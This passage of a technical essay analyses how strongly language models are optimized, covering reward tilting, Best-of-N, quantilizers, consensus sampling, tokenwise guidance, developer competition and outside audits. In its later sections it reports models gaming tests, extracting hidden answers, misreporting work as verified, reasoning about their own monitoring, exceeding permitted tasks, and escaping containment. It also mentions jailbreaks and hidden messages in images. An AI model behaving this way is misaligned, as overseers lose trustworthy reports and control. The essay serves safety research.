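These methods could supply part of the missing number, because a developer can use them to estimate rates of around one in 10,000 for harms that a judge can recognize, on prompts like those tested. With a ratio cap of 100, a service that gives a billion answers would need a base-model rate 10 million times lower than that to expect at most one harmful output. The hidden cost in Taylor's theorem also includes harms that no judge checks for.

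### Relying on the safer of several models

Some harms may be impossible to recognize from the output. For instance, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so that inspection provably can't detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a method for this case that doesn't require defining harm or knowing which models are safe.

The developer has k models and hopes that at least s of them are safe. Each attempt picks one model at random, draws an output y from it, and accepts y with probability

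(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) / (average of all k probabilities).

After R failed attempts, the algorithm returns nothing. The chance of drawing and accepting y in any one attempt equals the numerator, which can't exceed the average probability of y under the s safest models. The chance of a harmful output is therefore at most R times the average harm rate of those models.

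Suppose two of three models produce a harmful output once in a million draws, and the third always does. Picking a model at random gives a harm rate of about one in three. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 limits it to one in 100,000. If the developer then uses Best-of-N on the results, the limit is N times higher.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. If the two safe models share 20% of their probability, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30. Two safe models that write long texts may share almost no probability because they phrase things differently, so the method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers. It also fails if most of the models have the same fault, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) work on many models.

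The method was tested on 30 image prompts with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, but with so few prompts, the true rate of returning one could be as high as 12%, and the hidden-message source was deliberately easy to exclude. The algorithm gave no answer for 37% of prompts at R = 1 but answered every prompt at R = 4. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks failed attempts and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

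### What "base" means after reinforcement learning

All these bounds hold for any starting distribution, including a model already trained with reinforcement learning. But such a model no longer simply imitates people, so the reason for trusting it has to be different.

Earlier training also uses up some of the protection. In the three-output example, suppose a developer tilts the base model at λ = 0.5, adopts the result as the new base model, and tilts again at λ = 0.5. The result is the same as a single tilt at λ = 1, with an expected true reward of −1.26. The first tilt makes C 17 times more likely and the second about 12 times more, so C ends up 198 times more likely than in the original base model. This change is harder to see in the KL divergence, which is 0.10 for the first step and 0.42 for the second, but 1.20 from the original base model to the final one.

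One reason to keep trusting such a model is that reinforcement learning may mostly select from what the model learned in pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This is close to the conditioning hypothesis, except that training selects a character rather than a condition. If the persona selection account is right, the developer inherits the assistant's behaviour, and what the model learned about such characters from human text still matters.

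Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter post on the same work, leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. Anthropic says there that this training grew substantially during 2025, that it expects the growth to continue, and that heavily trained models may behave less like a simulated character. A commenter on the post contrasts the account with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computation than pre-training and distorts the existing character instead of selecting another.

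Angell and colleagues' results don't settle which account is right, but they show why a developer can't assume that further training has made the starting model safe. All five of their models had been through safety training, and each could still produce harmful outputs that a tilt could amplify. A developer who starts from such a model has to measure its harm rate again, because that rate can't be inferred from the people who wrote the original text or from the rate before that training.

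## Tilting each token, tilting the whole text, and compounding over steps

The limits so far treat each output as a single choice. But a language model chooses every token, and an agent chooses every action, so a developer can also apply a reward at each step. This takes far fewer draws than comparing finished texts, but it produces a different distribution from tilting the whole text unless the score at each step accounts for everything that could follow. Modest increases in probability at each step can multiply into an enormous increase over many steps.

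### The correct weight for the next token

Let x be the text so far, and let V(x) be the average of exp(λ r(y)) over all the ways the base model might finish it. Adding up the tilted probabilities of every text that starts with x gives p0(x) V(x) / Z. To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, a developer therefore has to choose the next token t with probability proportional to

p0(t | x) V(x followed by t).

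Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start from this rule and note that computing V exactly is typically intractable. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) separates the weight into a reward for the token itself and a "future correction" for the rewards of later tokens. Without the correction, the probabilities are right only at the last token.

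Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is a or b with equal probability. After a, the reward is 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and after b, the reward is always 1. At λ = 1, V is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 = 1.64 after a and 2.72 after b, so the whole-text tilt picks b with probability 2.72/4.36, or 0.62. A method without lookahead has no reward to apply to the first token, so it picks b half the time and tilts only the second token.

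| Method | P(b) | P(reward 2) | P(reward 0) | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Whole-text tilt | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.963 | 0.184 |
| Token tilt, no lookahead | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.951 | 0.204 |
| Token tilt by average reward | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.970 | 0.200 |

Without lookahead, the model returns the reward-2 output more often, but also ends up with nothing more often. If the reward model overrates the reward-2 output, a developer would underestimate the risk by calculating it from the whole-text tilt.

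The last row uses lookahead but averages the reward, when it should average exp(λ × reward). It weights the first token by exp(λ × average reward), where the average reward is 0.2 after a and 1 after b. This undervalues a, because averaging the exponential would give more weight to a's small chance of a high reward.

The correct choice also depends on λ. V is the same for a and b at λ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. Above that, the whole-text tilt prefers a, and the method without lookahead returns the reward-2 output too rarely instead of too often. Scores for partial texts that are right for one λ are therefore wrong for another.

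These scores can mislead a maximizer too. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when V is the available score, algorithms designed to maximize reward can achieve lower reward than algorithms designed to sample. In the two-step example at λ = 1, always choosing the token with the higher V selects b, which limits the reward to 1. Ten samples from the tilted distribution have an 84% chance of including the reward-2 output.

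### Scoring unfinished text

Early methods for guiding each token used rough substitutes for V. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) scores several candidate tokens at each step with a small reward model built from GPT-2 and adjusts the token probabilities by the predicted rewards. The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computation and process just the new token. Its training objective covers every prefix of a text, not only the finished text.

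Two later methods start from reward models for finished text. According to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), ARGS (2024) applies such a model directly to partial text, while Controlled Decoding (2024) uses it to train a separate model that scores partial text.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that the direct approach has no guarantee. The usual Bradley–Terry training compares only finished texts, so a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to partial texts. For example, it could give every partial text the same score and so provide no guidance until the last token.

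The paper's alternative is to train on partial texts and assume that each one has the same label as the finished text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* objects that a dataset usually contains only one or a few completions of any given beginning, so a good opening with a bad ending would count as a bad opening. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) warns that where a text breaks off can matter too, since stopping in the middle of a word can lower the score of an otherwise better text. Scoring less often avoids some of these problems, and scoring only complete outputs turns the method into Best-of-N.

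Nikulkov (2026) measured how much of a problem this is in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He trained reward models on pairs of responses and tested whether they could pick the better response from the full text and from the first half alone. He then trained new versions with two penalties, one for differences between the score at each token and the final score, and one for differences between the scores at neighbouring tokens. The table gives percent accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

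| Starting model | Standard, full text | Standard, first half | Retrained, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

The standard models did little better than guessing when given half a response. The retrained models did better on the same halves, so the halves contained useful evidence that the standard models had not learned to use. Retraining hardly changed accuracy on full responses.

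*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports evidence more favourable to ordinary reward models. On 50 prompts, the correlation between a reward model's partial and final scores was a moderate 0.51 after the first block of tokens, which is the hardest test, and 0.97 after the third. But both scores come from the same model. If it scores flattery too highly in both the opening and the full text, the correlation will be high and both scores will be wrong. Part of the correlation may also come from some prompts getting higher scores than others throughout, which doesn't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt.

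Nikulkov's retraining aims at the average final reward for a given prefix, the quantity in the last row of the two-step table. Even scores that matched this average exactly would therefore give slightly wrong probabilities for an exponential tilt. He also averages over the continuations in the training data, which may differ from those the base model would write. He reports that the scores only approximate the averages, with smaller errors for longer prefixes.

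A developer can estimate V itself by having the base model finish a partial text many times and averaging exp(λ r). But rare, high rewards dominate this average. In the two-step example, there is a 35% chance that none of ten completions of a earns the reward of 2, and the estimate of V would then be 1 instead of 1.64. Most estimates would miss an output as rare as C in the three-output example. The sampler would then seem safer than its target, as slow samplers did in the image experiments.

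### How small errors grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which small errors in the scores for partial text lead to large errors in the finished text. The base model picks each token from *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the developer wants texts without any *c*. In the correct distribution, every token is *a* or *b* with equal probability. If the estimate of V is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the model picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

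That is hard to notice in a short text. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is about 6% for 10 tokens, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. The relative error in the score is never more than 10%, but it pushes every choice in the same direction.

In their other example, the estimate of V is exactly right but arrives one token late. The developer wants a sequence with more ones than zeros, and the correct distribution picks a one 73% of the time. The late score reflects whether the previous choice was good, but it is the same for both candidates for the next token, so it can't affect the choice between them. The model therefore picks a one only half the time.

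Their algorithm, VGB, can use such late information because at each step it either adds a token or erases the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the scores. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this keeps errors from growing with length for a broad class of mistakes in the scores. They also show that errors don't build up in ordinary step-by-step sampling if the scores are consistent, meaning that they are the exact V for some other reward. Sampling then tilts the base model by that other reward, which may or may not be good.

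Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, turn consistency into a measure of error. The score of a partial text should equal the average score after one more step by the base model. They call the largest relative mismatch the Bellman error, ε. For step-by-step tilting over T steps, they prove that the total variation distance from the correct distribution is at most

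2Tε.

With 1,000 steps, this bound is useful only if ε is below 0.05%. Zhu and Lu say larger errors make the method too weak to help, but the formula is only an upper bound. In the example with a, b and c, ε is 5%, so the bound is already useless at 10 steps, although the actual distance is 6%.

Their other main theorem applies to every sampler that can draw from the base model and look up scores for partial texts. In the worst case, getting reasonably close to the correct distribution takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

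(1 + ε)^(2T/3).

At ε = 10%, this factor is 6.7 for 30 steps and 190 million for 300 steps. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the factor stays bounded (below 2 when ε = 1/T), and sequential Monte Carlo can reach the target in time polynomial in T.

Sampling can still take a long time. Suppose there are 100 steps, no step changes the score by more than a factor of two, and the developer accepts a total variation distance of 0.1. Zhu and Lu's theorem guarantees this accuracy if the sampler keeps about 12 million partial texts at ε = 1%, or 58,000 at ε = 0.1%. Fewer may be enough in practice. Treating each sentence, rather than each token, as a step also makes the number of steps, T, much smaller.

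Both papers measure distance from the reward-tilted distribution, and Zhu and Lu assume that the score of a finished text equals the target reward. Better scores for partial text therefore help a developer sample from the tilted distribution, but they don't correct a reward model that overrates finished texts.

### Why caps multiply

The efficiency of step-by-step sampling also makes it less safe. If c is one of three equally likely tokens, only one in 4 × 10¹⁷ texts of 100 tokens contains no c, so a developer could never find one by drawing whole texts. With an accurate V, rejecting unwanted tokens one at a time takes about 150 draws. This makes each allowed token only 1.5 times as likely, but the increases multiply over 100 steps, so each allowed text becomes 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a limit of 2 on the probability ratio at each step can permit a ratio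 of 2^T for the whole text. They present this as a computational advantage, but the number of draws also limits how much Best-of-N can raise a text's probability.

Similarly, quantilizing each of T steps with a cap of 1/q can raise a whole sequence's probability by a factor of up to (1/q)^T.

| Steps | Limit on the whole sequence, q = 0.5 | Limit on the whole sequence, q = 0.9 | q needed for a total limit of 10 |
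|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 0.794 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 8.2 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 38,000 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.998 |

To keep the total ratio over 1,000 steps to 10, the developer can exclude only the worst 0.2% of actions at each step.

According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In one of her examples, an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that many points. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that considers the games together chooses among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. A quantilizer with the same q in each game separately picks two numbers above 0.875. If all the harm comes from pairs with both numbers above 0.875, quantilizing the games together multiplies the expected harm by 8, while quantilizing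 them separately multiplies it by 64.

If each action instead causes its own harm and the harms add up, quantilizing each game multiplies the expected harm in that game by at most 8. The total expected harm then also grows by at most a factor of 8, however many games there are.

Taylor also describes a case where assuming this would be disastrous. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each action a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The AI could choose its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI, even though no single trade becomes more than twice as likely or does any harm on its own. Taylor thought that quantilizing each step separately was usually not dangerous, but left open what assumption about harm would permit it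 while ruling out this case.

### Quantilal control

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to agents whose actions affect what happens next. Her setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent is in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty that is never negative. Rewards and penalties add up over time, with later steps counting for less.

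Let f(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, after this discounting, and let f0(s) be the same share for the base policy. If the base policy's expected penalty is at most k, the new policy's guaranteed value is

Σ f(s) R(s) − k × (largest value of f(s)/f0(s)).

This is Taylor's worst-case formula, but it uses time spent in states instead of output probabilities. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximizes this value.

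The cap applies to states because an agent's earlier actions determine which situations it faces later. Suppose an agent reaches a state where serious mistakes are common only by choosing a particular option six times in a row, and the base policy has a 50% chance of choosing it each time. The base policy gets there one time in 64. An agent that keeps the better half of its actions at each step could get there every time. A limit of 10 on f(s)/f0(s) would keep that agent's share of time in the state to at most ten times the base policy's, whatever route it took.

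Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy always exists and needs only the current state and the time. If the discount on future steps is geometric, the current state is enough. Unlike a policy that maximizes reward, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random. It also can't always take the form of a top fraction, because the rules of the environment limit how an agent can divide its time among states.

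Her follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives an algorithm for the geometric case that uses linear programming, a standard way to optimize a linear quantity under linear constraints.

1. For each state s and action a, introduce a variable f(s, a) for the share of time the agent spends in s and takes a. These variables can't be negative, and they add up to one.
2. Require the shares to be consistent with the starting state, the discount and the transition probabilities.
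3. Allow no time in states that the base policy never visits.
4. Maximize a number g that is at most Σ f(s) R(s) − k f(s)/f0(s) for every state s that the base policy visits. This g is the guaranteed value.
5. In each state, take action a with probability f(s, a)/f(s).

The computation takes polynomial time, so finding a quantilal policy isn't fundamentally harder than finding an optimal one. If the agent chose among A, B and C repeatedly, with no other consequences, the quantilal policy would apply the quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every turn. With k = 0.016, its guaranteed average would be 1.88 per turn for any number of turns.

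The method removes the compounding only by assuming that each penalty depends on a single state and that the penalties add up. The share-trading case violates this assumption if the state is just the current price. A developer could include the full record of trades in the state, but then every sequence would have its own state, and the cap on states would become a cap on whole sequences. Kosoy also assumes that the agent knows the environment's rules and that the list of states is manageable. Neither is true for a language-model agent, whose state includes everything it has read and written. Kosoy left unknown environments to later work.

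### An agent that picks the best action every turn

If an agent draws four possible actions each turn and takes the one with the highest score, it draws 200 actions over 50 turns. The whole sequence can become up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as under the base model. Drawing 200 complete runs and keeping the best can make a sequence at most 200 times as likely, yet it takes 10,000 action draws.

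KL adds up over turns. Best-of-4 adds up to 0.64 nats per turn, so 16 turns can reach as much KL as the largest Best-of-N run by Gao and colleagues. After 33 turns, the total can exceed 20.8 nats, the level at which an agent could follow a reward-seeking policy every time in the hypothetical case from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Whether this is dangerous depends on the kind of harm. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting an important file on any turn, regardless of what happened earlier, then Best-of-4 raises that chance to at most four in a million. Over 50 turns, the expected number of deletions rises at most fourfold. But suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 10%. The base model completes the plan one time in 10 billion. If those actions always score highest, Best-of-4 takes each of them 34% of the time and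 completes the plan about one time in 43,000.

A single limit on the ratio for the whole run also allows more reward than separate limits for each turn. In a 1,000-turn version of Taylor's number game, the base distribution earns 500 points on average. If the ratio for the whole run is limited to 10, dividing that limit equally among the turns means using q = 0.998 each time, which earns about 1.2 extra points. Under the same limit, choosing from the top tenth of complete runs earns about 16 extra points, and returning the best of ten complete runs earns about 14.

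Choosing among complete runs works for a piece of text, a mathematical proof or a simulation, where the developer can discard the runs it doesn't choose. It doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or spends money, because a discarded run would already have had its effects. There, the developer could multiply the largest ratios allowed at each turn and return to sampling from the base model before the product exceeds a total limit. Choosing from the better half of the agent's actions has a ratio of 2, so a limit of 10 would allow it on only three turns, and the developer would have to decide which turns matter most.

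## Whether competition pushes optimization past safe levels

An agent that can choose selectively on only three turns will probably score lower on benchmarks than a rival that does so on every turn. The more limited agent's developer loses customers right away, while the harm avoided is rare, may be years away, and may fall on people who never used the product. Every developer therefore has a reason to strengthen the tilt a little, and λ, N and 1/q could gradually rise even if every developer would prefer to keep them low.

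### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10 points of profit. If both tilt equally strongly, each gets 5. If only one tilts strongly, its higher benchmark scores win it 7 points and leave the other with 3. A strong tilt also causes 4 points of expected harm, of which the developer pays for a tenth, or 0.4 points, and other people bear the rest. The table gives A's profit, then B's.

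| | B tilts weakly | B tilts strongly |
|---|---|---|
| A tilts weakly | 5, 5 | 3, 6.6 |
| A tilts strongly | 6.6, 3 | 4.6, 4.6 |

Each developer earns 1.6 points more by tilting strongly, whatever the other does. If both do so, each earns 4.6 points instead of 5, and other people bear 7.2 points of harm.

The argument fails if a strong tilt costs the developer more than the 2 points of business it wins. Liability could raise the cost that far if the developer had to pay for more than half the harm. But someone would have to trace the harm to the model, and a company can't pay more than its assets, so liability is weakest for the largest harms.

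Customers can also punish overoptimization that they notice, such as padded or flattering answers. If a developer that tilted strongly while its rival tilted weakly got only 4 points of the market instead of 7, tilting weakly would be the better choice for both.

Competition helps when everyone can measure where true reward peaks. Developers would then raise λ to the peak and stop, because going further would lower the score that customers compare. This could work for mathematics, where anyone can check an answer. It wouldn't prevent harm that the measure leaves out, including harm to people other than the customer and failures too rare to appear in a benchmark.

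### Recipes that drop the KL penalty

A drift toward stronger optimization could show up in published training recipes as a smaller weight on the KL penalty, because that weight is 1/λ. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 (λ = 25) as a common weight when a program can check the answers. Several developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, removed the penalty in 2025, making λ infinite.

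Their reasons mostly concerned performance and computing resources. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong argued that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training, so the penalty isn't necessary. Mistral argued similarly in *Magistral* (2025), adding that the penalty didn't justify the computation needed to run a second copy of the model. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the developers had two GPUs, which couldn't hold both copies in memory. According to *MiMo* (2025), removing the penalty let the model reach its full potential without making training less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removal as common practice and reports that it led to neither overoptimization nor instability.

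All of these reasons involve the kind of immediate gain that developers will take if the competition argument is right, though none refers to a competitor. The size of the gain from removing the penalty is unclear. *DAPO* reports raising a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 and measures the contribution of five changes, but removing the penalty wasn't one of them.

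A developer who cared only about accuracy might reward correct final answers and weaken or drop the KL penalty even without competitors. The *DAPO* team rewarded correct answers because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that a KL penalty keeps a model close to the text on which a learned reward model is reliable, and suggests that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can verify the answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in areas such as mathematics.

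### What a checkable reward changes

If an answer earns 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, a tilt at λ = 25 multiplies the odds of passing by exp(25), or about 72 billion. A base model that passes once in a million attempts would then pass more than 99.99% of the time. The standard version of GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these recipes modify, also divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers, which makes the effective λ even larger. At its usual weight, then, the penalty hardly limits how strongly training favours passing, so optimization is already strong before the penalty is dropped.

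The penalty does change which passing answers the model may settle on. The tilted distribution keeps passing answers in their original proportions, so in the earlier programming example a model that matches it would be right about 82% of the time. Without the penalty, every mixture of passing programs earns the full reward, so training could end with correct programs or with one trick that gets incorrect programs past the tests.

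A KL penalty doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that staying close to a reference model limits only the change in the probability of hacking. That probability is guaranteed to be small only if the reference model rarely hacks and the KL divergence is small. *ARMOR* adds that a model can collapse onto shortcuts with little increase in KL divergence if the reference model already uses them. A checkable reward weakens the case for a penalty, but how much depends on how often the checker is wrong and how the base model behaves.

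### Recipes that keep it

Sometimes a penalty improves the scores that developers compete on. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, a run without a penalty lost most of its variety within 40 steps, and its accuracy then stopped improving. A small penalty early in training, reduced over time, kept accuracy rising for longer. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end. The penalty in this paper measured the model's distance from a recent version of itself, so it stabilized training without tying the model to its original behaviour. Competition gives developers a reason to keep penalties like these, but also to set them at the weight that produces the best score, which may not be the safest weight.

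A recipe can also keep the penalty while letting the total tilt grow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty to stabilize training and reduce overfitting to spurious rewards, but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. The tilts add up, so four rounds at λ = 25 amount to a tilt of 100 from the original model. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), however, resetting the reference model gave a much higher true reward than weakening the penalty, although theory predicts the same final distribution. The path training takes evidently matters too, and a published penalty weight may be a poor guide to the total tilt or its effects.

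### Models that game their scoring

Open training recipes may not be typical of those the leading companies use. The *DAPO* team complained in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of their training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes reinforcement learning only in general terms.

There is little public evidence that companies sell larger values of N as a premium service. The closest example is the "ultra mode" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. R&D World reports that ultra mode raised a benchmark score from 88.8 to 91.9 by dividing work among several subagents. Dividing work this way uses more computation, but it isn't the same as drawing many answers and selecting one.

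There is better evidence that models exploit the tests used to score them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

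| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust, but their range shows how much the scoring rule affects a developer's incentives. If customers compared raw scores, a model that cheats would look more than twenty times as capable as it does under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure.

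OpenAI found similar behaviour in its own use of the model. In one case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, but the script had only assigned the known target value. In simulations of coding work inside the company, Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause and says the absolute rates remain low. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, however, Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

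OpenAI also tracked "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of evaluations. During training, the rate appeared to rise slightly overall but varied a lot between datasets.

We would expect these findings if developers were optimizing harder against imperfect scores, but there are other possible explanations. METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect cheating, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat. None of these findings is a direct measurement of λ, N or q. Showing that stronger optimization caused the behaviour would require comparing models that differ only in how strongly they were optimized.

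### When a developer holds back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

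Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones and better at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it also went ahead without asking the user's permission. Jain described having to balance keeping a model within its limits against the risk that it gives up too easily when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI had a more capable product and chose not to sell it, which a developer in the simple game would not do. The article calls such a decision rare for a major developer.

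The decision hurt OpenAI more because the company announced it one day before its annual developers' conference. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* also mentions a report that OpenAI had temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models. However, OpenAI had released two other models the week before and said more would follow soon, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

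The payoffs had probably changed as well. In July, two of OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and researchers and officials were calling for stronger oversight. The company could have lost far more from another visible failure than the 0.4 points in the game. Executives at its rival Anthropic had also called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the proposal. A developer gives up less by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same.

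The case is good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always prevail. It is weaker evidence about how strongly companies optimize their models, because OpenAI had already trained the model it decided not to release. These accounts don't indicate whether OpenAI will train the next one with a weaker tilt.

### A strength set by theory

Even a developer who intends to limit optimization may gradually allow more of it. In a forum discussion of soft optimization (methods designed to stop short of maximizing), one commenter worried that it would always be tempting to let an agent optimize slightly more. Each increase does little extra harm, and developers may notice a dangerous threshold only after crossing it.

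In the three-output example, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the expected proxy reward from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers the true reward only from 0.29 to 0.28. Three more steps of 0.1 bring the proxy reward to 1.13 and the true reward to −0.16. A developer who watches only the proxy will see a larger gain at each step.

The reply in the forum was that developers may be less tempted to change a value of q derived from theory than one picked by hand. This seems partly right, since a developer who departs from a formula has to explain why. But the formula for a quantilizer needs an estimate of k, the base model's average hidden cost, and a lower k gives a lower q. A developer who wants to optimize harder can therefore follow the formula and use an optimistic estimate of k. The formula still has an advantage, because other people can dispute the estimate if they have access to the base model.

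### What an outsider could verify

With enough access, an auditor could calculate λ from any two outputs with different rewards by dividing the change in their log odds by the difference in their rewards.

In the three-output example at λ = 1, the tilt raises the odds of B against A from 0.11 to 0.81, a factor of about 7.4. The natural logarithm of this factor is 2, and dividing it by the 2-point difference in reward gives λ = 1. If other pairs gave very different values of λ, the auditor would know that the model didn't match a tilted distribution with any single λ.

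The calculation requires the reward scores and probabilities from both models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, but not to the base model or the reward model.

N is harder to check from outside, because a returned answer looks the same whether the service drew one candidate or a hundred. An auditor who knew each output's base probability, meaning its probability before selection, could still catch some false claims about N. Best-of-N returns an output with at most N times its base probability, so if an answer has a base probability of 1% and the service returns it 30% of the time, N must be at least 30. This test works poorly for rare outputs, which matter most. If an output has a base probability of one in a million, Best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 answers on average, and the auditor would need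 tens of thousands of answers to distinguish that from Best-of-10.

An auditor also has to be free to publish the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Checking λ would take similar access, and two developers who promised each other to tilt weakly would each need it to tell whether the other had kept the promise.
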